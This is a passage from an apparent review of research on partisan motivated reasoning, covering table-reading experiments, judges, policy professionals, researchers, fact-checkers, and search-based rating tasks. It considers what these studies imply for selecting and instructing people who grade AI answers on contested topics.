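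In Sweden, Thérese Lind and colleagues asked people to read a table about refugees and crime. People read it correctly 69% of the time when it fitted their outlook and 51% when it didn't. Linköping University (2019), where Lind worked, reported that participants with greater analytical ability were less prone to this bias, the opposite of what Kahan predicts.

Nurse and Grant did find the amplifying effect, among 504 Australians who read data about climate change. Gustafsson and colleagues name a study by Strömbäck and colleagues as another exception to the general failure to find it, though Stagnaro and colleagues class that study's results as mixed. In the mask-mandate experiment by Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, unpaid participants who were skilled with numbers showed more bias than the less skilled. That resembles Kahan's pattern, but Stagnaro and colleagues count the experiment among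 the failures, presumably because chance could explain the difference.

Reviewers can disagree about how many replications have succeeded because they define success differently. Connor and colleagues list four earlier successful replications and say that they too "reproduce the motivated numeracy effect", although they found no greater polarisation among more numerate participants. For someone choosing raters, such a result supports only the claim that political bias exists.

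### Skill in defence of prior beliefs

Skilled reasoners might be defending their existing opinions on a question, whether or not those opinions are political. Yu and Opfer tested this with data from 1,000 Americans recruited through MTurk. Numeracy did not reliably widen the gap between left and right (P = 0.234). But when they replaced political outlook with participants' earlier opinions about the handgun ban or the skin cream, numerate people benefited more from data that agreed with them. This was true even for the skin cream, which is not a political topic.

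However, some odd results in the same data make the finding hard to trust. On the skin-cream problem, people were right 37% of the time when the data supported their prior opinion and 61% when the data contradicted it, the opposite of ordinary bias. More numerate people also did worse than less numerate ones whenever the correct answer was a decrease in rashes or crime. Both patterns could appear if some participants with low scores were answering carelessly, for instance by picking the first option, which in the handgun problem was a decrease in crime. Such careless answers could also make numeracy seem to strengthen the effect of prior beliefs.

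*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) separated the size of people's bias from its direction. More numerate people judged two fictitious studies with opposite results more evenly, so their bias was smaller overall. The results were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how far people's judgments leaned towards their own attitude.

### Five topics in a representative sample

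The best test so far used a large, representative sample, as Kahan and Peters had demanded. In January 2022, Stagnaro and colleagues gave the problem to 2,355 members of AmeriSpeak, a panel whose organisers select Americans at random instead of accepting volunteers. They first confirmed with one of the original experiment's authors that the panel was representative enough.

Each participant saw a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The tables used the same four numbers as the original, and the researchers again randomised which answer was correct. Participants first gave their position on the topic and took a nine-question numeracy test.

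People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was congenial. Numeracy helped as well, and it helped equally in both cases. The same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points for congenial answers and 11.0 points for uncongenial ones. The estimated interaction, which measures how far numeracy changed the political advantage, was 0.002 (P = 0.94). If numeracy really made no difference to the advantage, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 94% of the time. (The article's printed confidence interval for the overall effect of numeracy doesn't contain its own estimate, so the estimate and P value are safer to use there.)

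This result fits neither of the two predictions about skill. In the invented example earlier, 60% of less skilled raters judged an accurate answer correctly if it suited them, and 40% did if it didn't. If skilled raters followed the pattern that Stagnaro and colleagues found, those figures would be something like 80% and 60%, and the gap would still be 20 points.

The results for gun control alone ran in the opposite direction from the original. The political advantage was 19.2 points among people with numeracy scores below the median and only 1.9 points among those above it. On taxes, numeracy seemed to increase the advantage. Neither interaction was statistically significant (P = 0.089 and 0.069), and with only about 470 people per topic, some variation like this is likely to occur by chance. These results don't justify concluding that skill protects people from bias about guns but makes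 them more biased about taxes.

Stagnaro and colleagues also controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the facts, which reduced the political advantage only slightly, to 8.1 points, although such adjustments can't fully separate identity from prior belief. Agreement with a person's prior belief added another 6.1 points. Numeracy did not significantly affect either result.

This study deserves more weight than the original because it had twice as many participants and covered four more topics. It doesn't rule out that skill sometimes amplifies bias, since each person answered only one question, and the relation between skill and bias could differ in longer tasks or among people with exceptional mathematical training. A reasonable reading of all the table experiments is that numerate people are more accurate and, on average, about as partisan as everyone else.

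### Tables about COVID-19

In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) found no political bias for reasoning skill to strengthen. They collected their data in the last week of October 2020, just before the American presidential election. The main analysis covered 1,114 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant read one table about a skin cream and another about one of five COVID-19 topics: lockdowns, masks, vaccines, the drug hydroxychloroquine or symptoms.

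Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every table. Across the four political subjects combined, the odds of a correct answer were almost identical for congenial and uncongenial results, with an odds ratio of 0.99, and numeracy did not change this.

Prior beliefs seemed to matter. In the table on symptoms, which was meant to be politically neutral, 86% of people concluded that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, regardless of what the numbers showed, so most people answered correctly only when the data supported that conclusion.

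The experiment is weaker evidence about skill. In the political tables, people who scored higher on the numeracy test were no more likely to answer correctly than those who scored lower. If participants weren't using their mathematical skills much, the experiment had little chance of showing whether they used them selectively.

The vaccine result also comes from a time when no COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public and Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, had expressed doubts about taking one approved under President Trump. Maguire and colleagues therefore predicted that *Democrats* would be better at reading data that showed more side effects. Supporters of the two parties may not yet have known which conclusion fit their side. The study can't show how raters would judge answers about vaccines now that opinions are more settled.

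### Why better-informed people can still disagree more

Survey results seem to suggest that reasoning skill strengthens the bias. A 2012 study by Kahan and others found that concern about climate change rose with numeracy among Democrats and fell with it among Republicans. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found that people who knew more science were more divided along political or religious lines about stem cell research, the Big Bang and evolution.

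Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, asked how common this pattern is. They surveyed two samples of Americans, 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 scientific issues, including climate change, vaccines, genetically modified food and whether the gender wage gap is due to sexism. Their measure of sophistication combined how well people resisted tempting wrong answers to short puzzles, how willing they were to change their minds in response to evidence, and how well they avoided finding depth in randomly generated nonsense.

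In the second sample, more sophisticated Democrats were more likely to accept that the climate is warming (a correlation of 0.40), while more sophisticated Republicans were less likely to (−0.16). Evolution and the Big Bang showed the same split, but no issue did in the first sample. In that sample, sophistication correlated with accepting global warming among Democrats (0.30) and was almost unrelated to it among Republicans (−0.04). The second sample's results need some caution because the researchers kept participants who had failed at least one attention check, about 45% of the sample.

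On most issues, sophistication either correlated with accepting the scientific position in both parties or made little difference. On vaccines, for example, the correlations were between 0.31 and 0.48 among both Democrats and Republicans. Across all issues, parties and samples, Pennycook and colleagues found a positive correlation in 40 of 68 cases and a negative one in only six.

That count damages Kahan's theory less than it seems to, because many of the issues, such as acupuncture and detox diets, barely divided the parties. The theory predicts amplification only where a belief has become a sign of group identity, and Kahan and colleagues say that such beliefs are rare. Climate change is one such case, and it is where the results fit the theory best. Still, the results suggest that an employer shouldn't assume sophisticated raters will be especially divided on every subject in political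 news.

The results of the climate surveys and the table experiments are compatible because the surveys measure beliefs people have formed over many years, while the experiments measure how people read one set of figures. Skilled people could read every table as fairly as others do and still become more polarised if they take in more information from sources that favour one side.

For example, suppose two people on opposite sides each start out 50% sure that a handgun ban reduces crime. The left-wing person reads only reports that support the ban, and the right-wing person reads only reports that oppose it. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.2. After two reports, their odds are 1.44 to 1 in opposite directions, so one is 59% sure that the ban works and the other 41%. After ten reports, the odds are 6.2 to 1, and the figures are 86% and 14%. Keen readers have moved much further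 apart than casual ones, although neither has misread anything. (They could be faulted for not allowing for how one-sided their reading was.)

In *Pro-Science Beliefs*, Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025) credit Pennycook with a similar explanation. Analytical people may simply have more detailed prior beliefs, and so differ more in how they respond to new information. It is also possible that skilled people defend their side when they choose what to read or when they argue, even if they don't when they interpret a table. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because researchers did not randomly assign anyone's skill, politics or reading.

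The effect of reasoning skill may also depend on how much people value being rational. In their first study, of 470 Americans, Yilmaz and Ståhl found that analytical thinking was associated with less acceptance of scientific findings among conservatives who placed little value on being rational, and with more acceptance among conservatives who valued it highly. This interaction did not recur for science beliefs in their second study, so it offers only tentative support for testing raters' commitment to evidence as well as their ability.

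### Analytical thinking and political headlines

Judging a headline is more like answering a survey than reading a table, because people usually have only their existing beliefs to go on. Sultan, Tump and colleagues' meta-analysis of 31 American headline experiments fits this. People who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they also showed a stronger tendency to accept headlines that matched their politics, a pattern the researchers call motivated reflection.

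This is the best evidence that reasoning skill can accompany more partisan verdicts, since it comes from a very large number of judgments. But it doesn't show that people used their skill to protect an identity, because analytical people may also know more about politics and so have firmer expectations about which headlines are plausible. The headline experiments by Gawronski, Ng and Luke and the German study by Stolp and colleagues also found that partisan bias was at most weakly linked to truth sensitivity or political knowledge.

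Yilmaz and Ståhl describe a growing consensus that analytical thinking usually improves reasoning about contested topics, or at least doesn't make bias worse. This fairly describes the table experiments but is too optimistic for headlines and climate beliefs.

Grading an AI answer can resemble either task. If the answer reports figures from a study that the rater has open, grading is much like reading the table, and skill should help without making the verdict more partisan. If the answer makes a general claim about gun control and the rater judges it from memory, the headline experiments are a better guide, and skilled raters might be somewhat more divided. No experiment has directly compared the two situations with people who grade AI answers.

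### Selecting raters with a reasoning test

Selecting raters with a reasoning test would probably improve accuracy. In both the original handgun experiment and the AmeriSpeak study, numerate people gave more correct answers overall. The improvement is likely to be largest when the test resembles the work. A numeracy test should help an employer find people who can check a percentage, but it may be little help in finding people who can judge a historical claim.

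The test probably wouldn't remove much partisan bias, and the fourth headline experiment by Gawronski and colleagues can be used to estimate how much would remain. Suppose an employer selected raters with twice the average participant's truth sensitivity, and their acceptance thresholds were the same as everyone else's, which is reasonable to assume if skill and bias are nearly unrelated.

| | Average participant | Twice the truth sensitivity |
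|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 60% | 70% |
| Extra acceptance of congenial headlines | 30 points | 27 points |
| Share of mistakes that favour the rater's side | 69% | 72% |

The selected raters would make a quarter fewer mistakes. But they would still accept far more headlines from their own side than from the other, and their remaining mistakes would be just as lopsided. If skilled people also have more partisan thresholds, as the meta-analysis suggests, both imbalances would be somewhat larger.

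An employer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily take the improvement as a sign that the bias had gone.

Selection could also change the political balance of the workforce. In the European study by Connor and colleagues, egalitarian participants scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on numeracy than hierarchical ones. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and an employer hires the top tenth of a pool split evenly between the two outlooks, about 62% of those hired will be egalitarian. But in the original American experiment, people on the right scored slightly higher, so which side gains depends on the pool and the test. An employer who wants equal numbers from each side would have to set a separate pass mark for each group or recruit more applicants from the side that passes less often.

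## Whether subject expertise and professional training protect judgment

If a reasoning test can't remove partisan bias, an employer might hire specialists instead. A criminologist who grades the answer about handgun restrictions knows the research on gun laws, including which findings other researchers failed to reproduce. Criminologists are also trained to judge evidence, for example by checking what happened in comparable places before crediting a law with a fall in crime. An accountant who is just as good with numbers may have neither this knowledge nor this training.

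Knowledge of a field could protect judgment or distort it. Someone who has read the gun-law literature is harder to mislead but also has more objections to raise against an unwelcome study. Professional training is more likely to protect judgment, because it usually comes with feedback on mistakes and shared rules about what counts as a good reason.

On Kahan's account, people are better off siding with their group whenever the social harm of dissent, *S*, exceeds the expected harm from the factual error, *p* × *H*. If a criminologist who gets crime statistics wrong in public also loses some professional standing, *R*, the condition becomes *S* > *p* × *H* + *R*. A large *R* favours accuracy, but only if colleagues notice errors and object to them equally, whichever side they favour. If most colleagues share the same politics, they may forgive errors that support their views.

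### Judges and lawyers on legal problems

The best evidence that training can protect judgment comes from law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and asked everyone to rule as a judge would.

In one problem, a law forbids leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants have left 400 large, refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that the defendants were construction workers building a fence to keep such people out.

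A judge could reasonably rule either way on whether a reusable container is debris, but the ruling shouldn't depend on who left it there. The researchers could therefore detect bias without a correct ruling to compare against. Prior beliefs about immigration also had little legitimate reason to affect the rulings, since they don't help to decide what counts as debris.

The table shows the percentage of people who found that the defendants broke the law. Among the cultural groups in Kahan's scheme, hierarchical individualists were expected to be harsher on the aid workers, and egalitarian communitarians harsher on the fence builders.

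| Group and outlook | Aid workers | Fence builders |
|---|---|---|
| Public, hierarchical individualists | 77% | 41% |
| Public, egalitarian communitarians | 52% | 74% |
| Law students, hierarchical individualists | 63% | 36% |
| Law students, egalitarian communitarians | 43% | 32% |

Among the public, changing the defendants moved one group by 36 points and the other by 22 points in the opposite direction, an average bias of 29 points. Among law students, hierarchical individualists moved by 27 points in the expected direction, but egalitarian communitarians moved by 11 points in the unexpected direction, so the average bias was only 8 points. The change hardly affected lawyers, 25% to 40% of whom found a violation regardless of their outlook or who the defendants were.

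In the other problem, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, warning it that a job applicant was on the opposing side of the abortion debate. The officer claimed not to have known that the leak was illegal, and participants had to decide whether that was a defence. The researchers varied whether the centre supported or opposed abortion. By the same calculation, the bias was 11 points among the public and 18 among law students. Among lawyers, between 82% and 95% of each group ruled against the officer.

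Kahan and colleagues also estimated the bias with a statistical model that used people's exact scores on the cultural scales. Averaged over both problems, the bias was 22 points for the public, with a margin of error of 6, and −5 points for judges, with a margin of 12. Judges therefore leaned slightly opposite to the expected direction, but their figure is indistinguishable from zero. The results were about 20 times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times as likely as if they had a bias of 5 points, so a small bias remains possible.

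### What protected the judges

The same judges disagreed along cultural lines about climate change, the legalisation of marijuana and other risks, much as the public did. Their general reasoning skill was the same for both sets of questions, so it can't explain why they were even-handed on the legal problems. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgment protects people from identity-protective cognition only within their own field.

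Their explanation is that experts learn to recognise patterns. An experienced doctor who hears a patient's symptoms quickly thinks of a few plausible diseases, which determine the tests the doctor orders. Careful analysis comes afterwards, and would be useless if the right disease had never come to mind. Over years of practice, experts correct their first impressions by analysing past successes and failures. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called the lawyer's version of this ability "situation sense". On this account, a judge who reads about the water containers notices the legally relevant features and gives little attention to the defendants' politics.

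Practising lawyers did as well as judges, so the protection against bias didn't seem to depend on experience as a judge. Law students were only modestly less biased than the public, although all had completed at least one semester and many came from Harvard or Yale. Legal practice may provide the additional protection. It is also possible that students who handle such problems even-handedly are more likely to stay in the profession, since the researchers compared different people instead of following the same people through their careers.

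Explaining a professional rule to lay raters in their guidelines is probably a poor substitute for training and years of practice. Saks and Borgida (2026), in *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, explained to Americans that courts are expected to follow past decisions, then asked whether they would have upheld precedent in two recent Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on the powers of federal agencies. Participants' political ideology influenced their answers as well as their attitudes to precedent, to a degree that depended on the case. The study had no judges for comparison, and a decision on abortion involves values that a dispute about water containers may not.

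The experiment with judges has a limit that matters for other professions. Lawyers and judges mostly agreed about the right ruling in both problems, and politics has little room to affect an answer that a profession has already settled. The same people might show more bias on a question that divides their profession.

The comparison between law and risk is also imperfect. The legal problems asked people to apply a rule to facts they had just read, while the risk questions asked how serious they thought a danger was, with no evidence to assess. Two judges could disagree about climate change simply because they read different newspapers. To show that the protection does not extend beyond law, researchers would need to give judges new evidence about the climate and vary whether it suited their outlook.

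### Party differences in real court opinions

Court records seem to contradict the experiment. Lu and Chen (2025), in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, analysed 318,474 opinions by judges on the US circuit courts (federal appeal courts) from 1891 to 2013. They removed the names of people and places, then trained language models to predict from the first 512 words of an opinion whether its author was a Democrat or a Republican. They used a separate method to predict the author's party from the earlier cases the opinion cited.

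A score of 0.5 means the predictions were no better than guessing, and 1 means they were always right. Predictions from the prose scored above 0.5 throughout the period and rose towards 0.8 after 1950. Predictions from citations were much weaker but still better than chance. When the researchers assigned parties to judges at random and retrained the models, the score fell to about 0.5, so the method does not find patterns where there are none.

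Lu and Chen interpret this predictability as motivated reasoning. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and the lawyers on each side cite all the relevant precedents, so judges of both parties should see similar arguments. But judges can write differently without ruling unfairly. Democrats and Republicans may have had different careers before joining the bench, and they may sincerely disagree about how to interpret statutes. A model could also beat chance by recognising an opinion's period or region, because one party's presidents appointed most of the judges in some periods.

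The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Kahan and colleagues tested whether a legally irrelevant detail changed a ruling, while Lu and Chen tested whether an opinion's wording and citations contained any trace of the author's party. In real appeals, the law also requires judges to make value judgments on some questions. Kahan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, though they consider its design ambiguous. In that experiment, judges' politics affected their views on whether the death penalty was constitutional but not their rulings on evidence.

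The jobs also differ. Kahan's volunteers sat in state courts, whereas presidents choose circuit judges, often taking their views into account. Nothing was at stake in the experiment, and the participants knew that researchers were studying legal reasoning.

The court records contain some evidence that colleagues affect how judges write. On panels with judges from both parties, the score for predicting a judge's party fell by 0.032 when based on prose and by 0.038 when based on citations. The drop for prose is about a tenth of the distance between chance and 0.8, the score that prose approached after 1950. Dissenting votes were 0.6 percentage points more common on these panels, so judges wrote in a less partisan way but didn't agree more.

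Ambition can make professional judgment more partisan. When a Supreme Court seat was vacant, judges who were contenders for it became more partisan in the cases they cited, by 0.017. Presidents fill those seats and may prefer an ally. A professional reputation protects judgment only if the people who reward it want impartiality.

A judge's ruling corresponds to a rater's verdict, and a judicial opinion corresponds to the written explanation that sometimes comes with the verdict. Explanations that reveal raters' politics are a reason to examine their verdicts, but they don't prove that the verdicts are biased.

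### Development professionals reading data

The evidence from economics is less encouraging. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, both of which require staff to be impartial. They used the table from the motivated numeracy experiment. About a fifth of the staff saw the usual version about a skin cream. The others saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of whether raising the minimum wage made the poorest 40% of the population better or worse off.

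On the skin cream, 65% of staff answered correctly, but on the minimum wage only 45% did, which is worse than guessing. Staff also rated their views on inequality from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (larger differences are needed as an incentive). When the data showed that a higher minimum wage had reduced poor people's incomes, those at 1 were 6.3 percentage points less likely to be right than those in the middle. When the data showed the opposite, those at 10 were 7.2 points less likely to be right. Views on inequality made no detectable difference to answers about the skin cream.

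Two staff members at 3 and 8 on the scale would be about 7.5 points more accurate, on average, when the data suited them, because each step on the scale changed accuracy by 1.4 points for one result and 1.6 for the other. In the AmeriSpeak study of ordinary Americans, the advantage was 9.3 points. The two studies differ in their topics and measures of politics, but there is no sign that working in development policy removed the bias.

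Most of the 20-point drop in accuracy between the two topics probably has a cause other than bias, though Banuri and colleagues treat it as further evidence of bias. The average respondent was close to the middle of the scale, at 4.2 in the British department and 4.9 in the World Bank, and a person's position on the scale accounted for only a few points. The minimum-wage problem gave an argument for each result before showing the numbers, so some people may have answered from the arguments rather than the data.

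Expertise in the subject helped little. Staff whose highest degree was in economics were 7.4 points more accurate, but their advantage was as large on the skin cream question as on the minimum wage question, so it seems to have come from statistical training rather than knowledge of wages. Staff who worked on poverty were no more accurate than others. The researchers didn't report whether views on inequality affected economists' answers less than other people's.

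These professionals may have done worse than the judges because the task was further from their ordinary work. Judges routinely rule on ambiguous statutes. Someone who designs anti-poverty programmes knows the subject, but may rarely have to work out percentages from a table of four numbers and may rely on a colleague's analysis, so they lack a practised method for solving the problem.

Banuri and colleagues also had 81 economists from the British department answer alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12%, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem a second time.

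### Researchers assessing and producing evidence

Specialists who review each other's research do a job much like grading AI answers, because they read an argument and judge whether the evidence supports it. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe two experiments on such reviewers. Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two versions of a manuscript on students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists had better or worse well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists gave higher ratings to the version that favoured the activists. Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to rate a fictitious study of relations between a majority and minorities. The research design was always the same, but the researchers rated it higher when the study's conclusion supported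 left-liberal views.

These reviewers were working in or near their own fields and using a method they had used for years, yet their judgments still depended on the study's conclusion. Professional rules may explain why the judges did better. Judges are required to treat the defendants' politics as irrelevant, but reviewers have no such rule about a study's conclusion, because a surprising result really is more likely to come from a flawed study, as the example of Lena and Rob showed. A reviewer can therefore mark down an unwelcome finding and sincerely believe this is good practice. The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from expectations about which results are likely to be sound and how much from a wish to protect a side.

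The Norwegian result also points to a danger that the judges didn't face. If most members of a field have similar politics, their errors won't cancel out, and a panel of them could agree on a biased verdict.

Politics may also affect the findings that specialists produce. Banuri and colleagues report that Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu estimated economists' politics from the wording of their earlier papers, and that these estimates predicted the size of the effects the economists later reported on questions such as taxation and labour demand. Because the estimates came from earlier papers, it is less likely that the findings changed the economists' politics. But economists choose their fields and methods, and these could influence both their wording and their results.

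Borjas and Breznau tried to avoid this problem by using an experiment in which every team had the same data and question. The 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, first stated whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, then tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

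The average estimate was +0.014 for teams that favoured immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. The gap between the teams for and against immigration was small, at 0.033, but it grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for differences between the teams, mainly in their academic disciplines. The adjusted gap is as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the adjusted estimates. Borjas and Breznau attribute about two thirds of the gap to five decisions about how to design the analysis. In a blind review by other participants, teams at both political extremes received lower marks for their methods than moderate teams did.

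Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) disputed the result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but found that the gap depended on how Borjas and Breznau had sorted the teams by discipline. The adjustment compares teams within the same category, so a team that is alone in its category drops out. Four teams and their 80 estimates dropped out this way, and those estimates went against the hypothesis. With the four teams restored, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

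The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes more of the critique, in which Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three: the one that Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants. They also argue that when a gap is almost absent from the raw data and appears only after an adjustment, researchers need a good theoretical reason for the adjustment.

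Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the charge of a coding error is false and that the critique contains no new evidence warranting a correction. They also noted that their original article acknowledged its small sample. That sample size is the main problem, because few of the teams opposed immigration. A result that depends on how four teams are treated is weak evidence, whoever is right about the coding. But 71 teams are also too few to rule out that researchers' politics has a moderate effect.

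The meaning of the estimates is uncertain too. Borjas and Breznau treat a rise in support for social programmes as a result that pro-immigration researchers would welcome. A reader of the blog post objects that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce that support.

### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are the specialists whose verdicts are most often used to check everyone else's. Like judges, they have written standards and publish the reasons for their verdicts, so colleagues and critics can find mistakes. But they may deal with vaccines one day and tariffs the next, so they often lack specialist knowledge of the subject.

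In the study by Allen and colleagues described earlier, the ratings of any two professionals correlated at 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on others. A standard formula shows how much an employer would gain by averaging several of them. If *r* is the correlation between two fact-checkers and *k* is the number whose ratings are averaged, the expected correlation between that average and the average of another *k* fact-checkers is:

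*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Two fact-checkers judging a political article have a combined reliability of 0.72 (1.12 / 1.56), slightly higher than that of one fact-checker on other articles. With three, it is 0.79. An employer who wants equally reliable reference verdicts on all subjects would therefore need about twice as many fact-checkers for political articles.

However, agreement among fact-checkers can't show whether they are neutral, because averaging their ratings doesn't remove a bias they all share. The lower agreement on political articles could mean only that political claims are harder to judge.

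Researchers could test fact-checkers for partisan bias with the method that Kahan and colleagues used on judges. They could take an obscure claim about, say, a state's school spending, attribute it to a Democrat for half of the fact-checkers and to a Republican for the rest, and compare the verdicts. The speaker's party might affect how plausible the claim seems at first, but it should make no difference once a fact-checker has found the spending figures. This test would be more informative than counting how often fact-checkers rule against each party, since one party's politicians may make more false claims.

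### A specialist who grades AI answers

The judges had years of practice with a familiar kind of problem, and they had a professional rule about what to ignore. Grading AI answers only partly meets these conditions.

An answer on a contested topic often covers more than one field. The answer about handgun restrictions might describe the fall in crime, attribute part of it to the law, and add that courts are likely to uphold the law. A criminologist is trained to assess the second claim but is close to a layperson on the third, and might view it as politically as the judges viewed climate change. An employer could divide such answers into claims and send each to a suitable specialist. That would cost more, and it would help only with claims that some profession has a settled way of judging.

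Specialists may also lose some of their protection when they leave their usual workplace. Colleagues who would notice a careless statement at a conference never see an anonymous rating, so *R* may fall close to zero. Specialists also stop getting feedback unless the employer audits their work. Expertise does not guarantee accuracy in an unfamiliar task either, as the specialists who checked AI research reports showed.

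Written rules could restore some of the protection. For example, raters might have to assess a study's methods before they read its conclusion, or ignore which party passed a law. Specialists can probably follow such rules better than laypeople, because the rules resemble ones specialists already know. But the case of the Norwegian reviewers suggests that knowing how to assess a research design isn't enough if raters can see the conclusion.

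An employer could hire specialists from several disciplines to avoid a panel that leans one way, but this would help only if their politics or methods differ. Recording the specialists' views on the topic would at least show whether the panel was unbalanced.

An employer could also test specialists directly by changing a detail that has no bearing on accuracy. For example, half the criminologists could grade an answer saying a Democratic governor signed the handgun law, and the other half could grade the same answer with a Republican governor. Kahan and colleagues had 253 judges rule on two problems each and still had a margin of error of 12 points. With 25 specialists grading two answers each, the margin would be about 38 points, too wide to detect even the bias they found in the public. If each specialist graded 40 answers, the margin could fall to about 9 points at best.

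## How the design of the rating task changes the bias

Even if careful hiring leaves much of the bias in place, an employer can still change what raters do before they reach a verdict. In the simplest task, a rater reads the answer about handgun restrictions and judges it from memory. The employer could instead require the rater to search for evidence first, or could provide the evidence, do the arithmetic for the rater, or present arguments from both sides. Researchers have tested all these changes, mainly with news articles, short claims and tables of data. Some changes reduced political disagreement, while others had no effect or made people believe more false stories.

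### Searching before judging

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned American MTurk workers to one of three versions of a rating task. Everyone opened a news article and rated it from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). One group did no research. A second group had to search for evidence before rating and paste in a link to the best page they found. A third group reviewed up to four of the links the second group had submitted: the most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall. In each version, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each of 368 articles.

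The researchers averaged the liberal and conservative ratings of each article separately, then calculated how closely the two averages correlated. The articles came from the studies by Allen and Godel described earlier.

| Articles | No research | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| Allen's set, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Allen's set, other | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
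| Godel's set | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Looking at evidence brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together, especially on the political articles in Allen's set, but it made almost no difference on Godel's set.

A correlation can also rise because raters become less erratic, whatever their politics. Applied to the agreement between individual raters, the formula used earlier for averaging fact-checkers gives a correlation between two random groups of 18 of about 0.93 without research, 0.94 after searching and 0.95 after reviewing links. Steadier ratings therefore explain a rise of only 0.01 or 0.02, and most of the improvement must come from the two sides moving closer together.

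Agreement between the sides doesn't show that they were right, so Resnick and colleagues also compared the raters with four journalists, who did their own searches. The researchers calculated how many lay raters it took to predict a journalist's rating as accurately as one, two or three other journalists could. The table rounds these numbers up to whole raters.

| Lay raters needed to match | No research | Own search | Others' links |
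|---|---|---|---|
| One journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Two journalists | more than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Three journalists | more than 54 | 16 | more than 54 |

Lay raters did worse on the political articles in Allen's set. It took 16 of them to match two journalists, and even 54 couldn't match three.

Searching helped conservatives in particular. Without research, even 18 conservatives couldn't match one journalist, but after searching, six could. For liberals, the number needed fell only from four to three. The searches may have corrected conservatives' mistakes. They may also have led everyone to the mainstream press, whose view of a story journalists are likely to share. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether the journalists leaned to one side.

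### Who stayed to do the searching

The search version had longer instructions, and more people dropped out or failed the qualifying test. 28% of the workers assigned to search qualified, compared with 41% of those assigned to do no research. The searchers who qualified may have been more diligent or more skilled, which could explain some of their advantage. The employer also paid them $1 per article instead of 50 cents.

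Dropout can't easily explain the results for raters who reviewed other people's links. About 39% of them qualified, almost the same as in the group that did no research, yet liberals and conservatives agreed most in this version. Reviewing evidence probably does reduce political disagreement, then, although these raters also earned $1 per article. How much searching improves accuracy is less certain. (Facebook, which had tried using crowd workers to flag misinformation, funded the study, and Resnick had been a paid consultant to the company until May 2020.)

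### When searching increases belief in false stories

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that seem to contradict this. The researchers asked Americans to judge popular news articles, and encouraged or required some of them to search online first. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to call a false or misleading article true.

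In the second experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false or misleading.

Aslett and colleagues think the cause is "data voids", subjects or phrases for which a search engine finds little reliable information. One article warned that COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates could lead to an "engineered famine", a phrase reliable outlets rarely use. No search for "famine" without the word "engineered" returned an unreliable news site, but 63% of searches that included the word did.

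In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded searches like these with a browser extension. Of the searches for a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. The increase in belief appeared among people who got unreliable results but not among those whose results were all very reliable. However, the researchers didn't choose what each person found, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as skill at using a search engine.

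Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who called an article true.

| Experiment | True articles | False or misleading articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.2 | +5.7 |
| 2 | +2.1 | +7.1 |
| 3 | +4.7 | +6.6 |
| 4 | +3.0 | +6.7 |
| 5 | +15.0 | +10.7 |

In signal detection terms, searching mostly lowered people's threshold for accepting any article as true. It did little to help them tell true articles from false ones, and may have made them worse at it in the second, third and fourth experiments, where people gave a verdict before searching.

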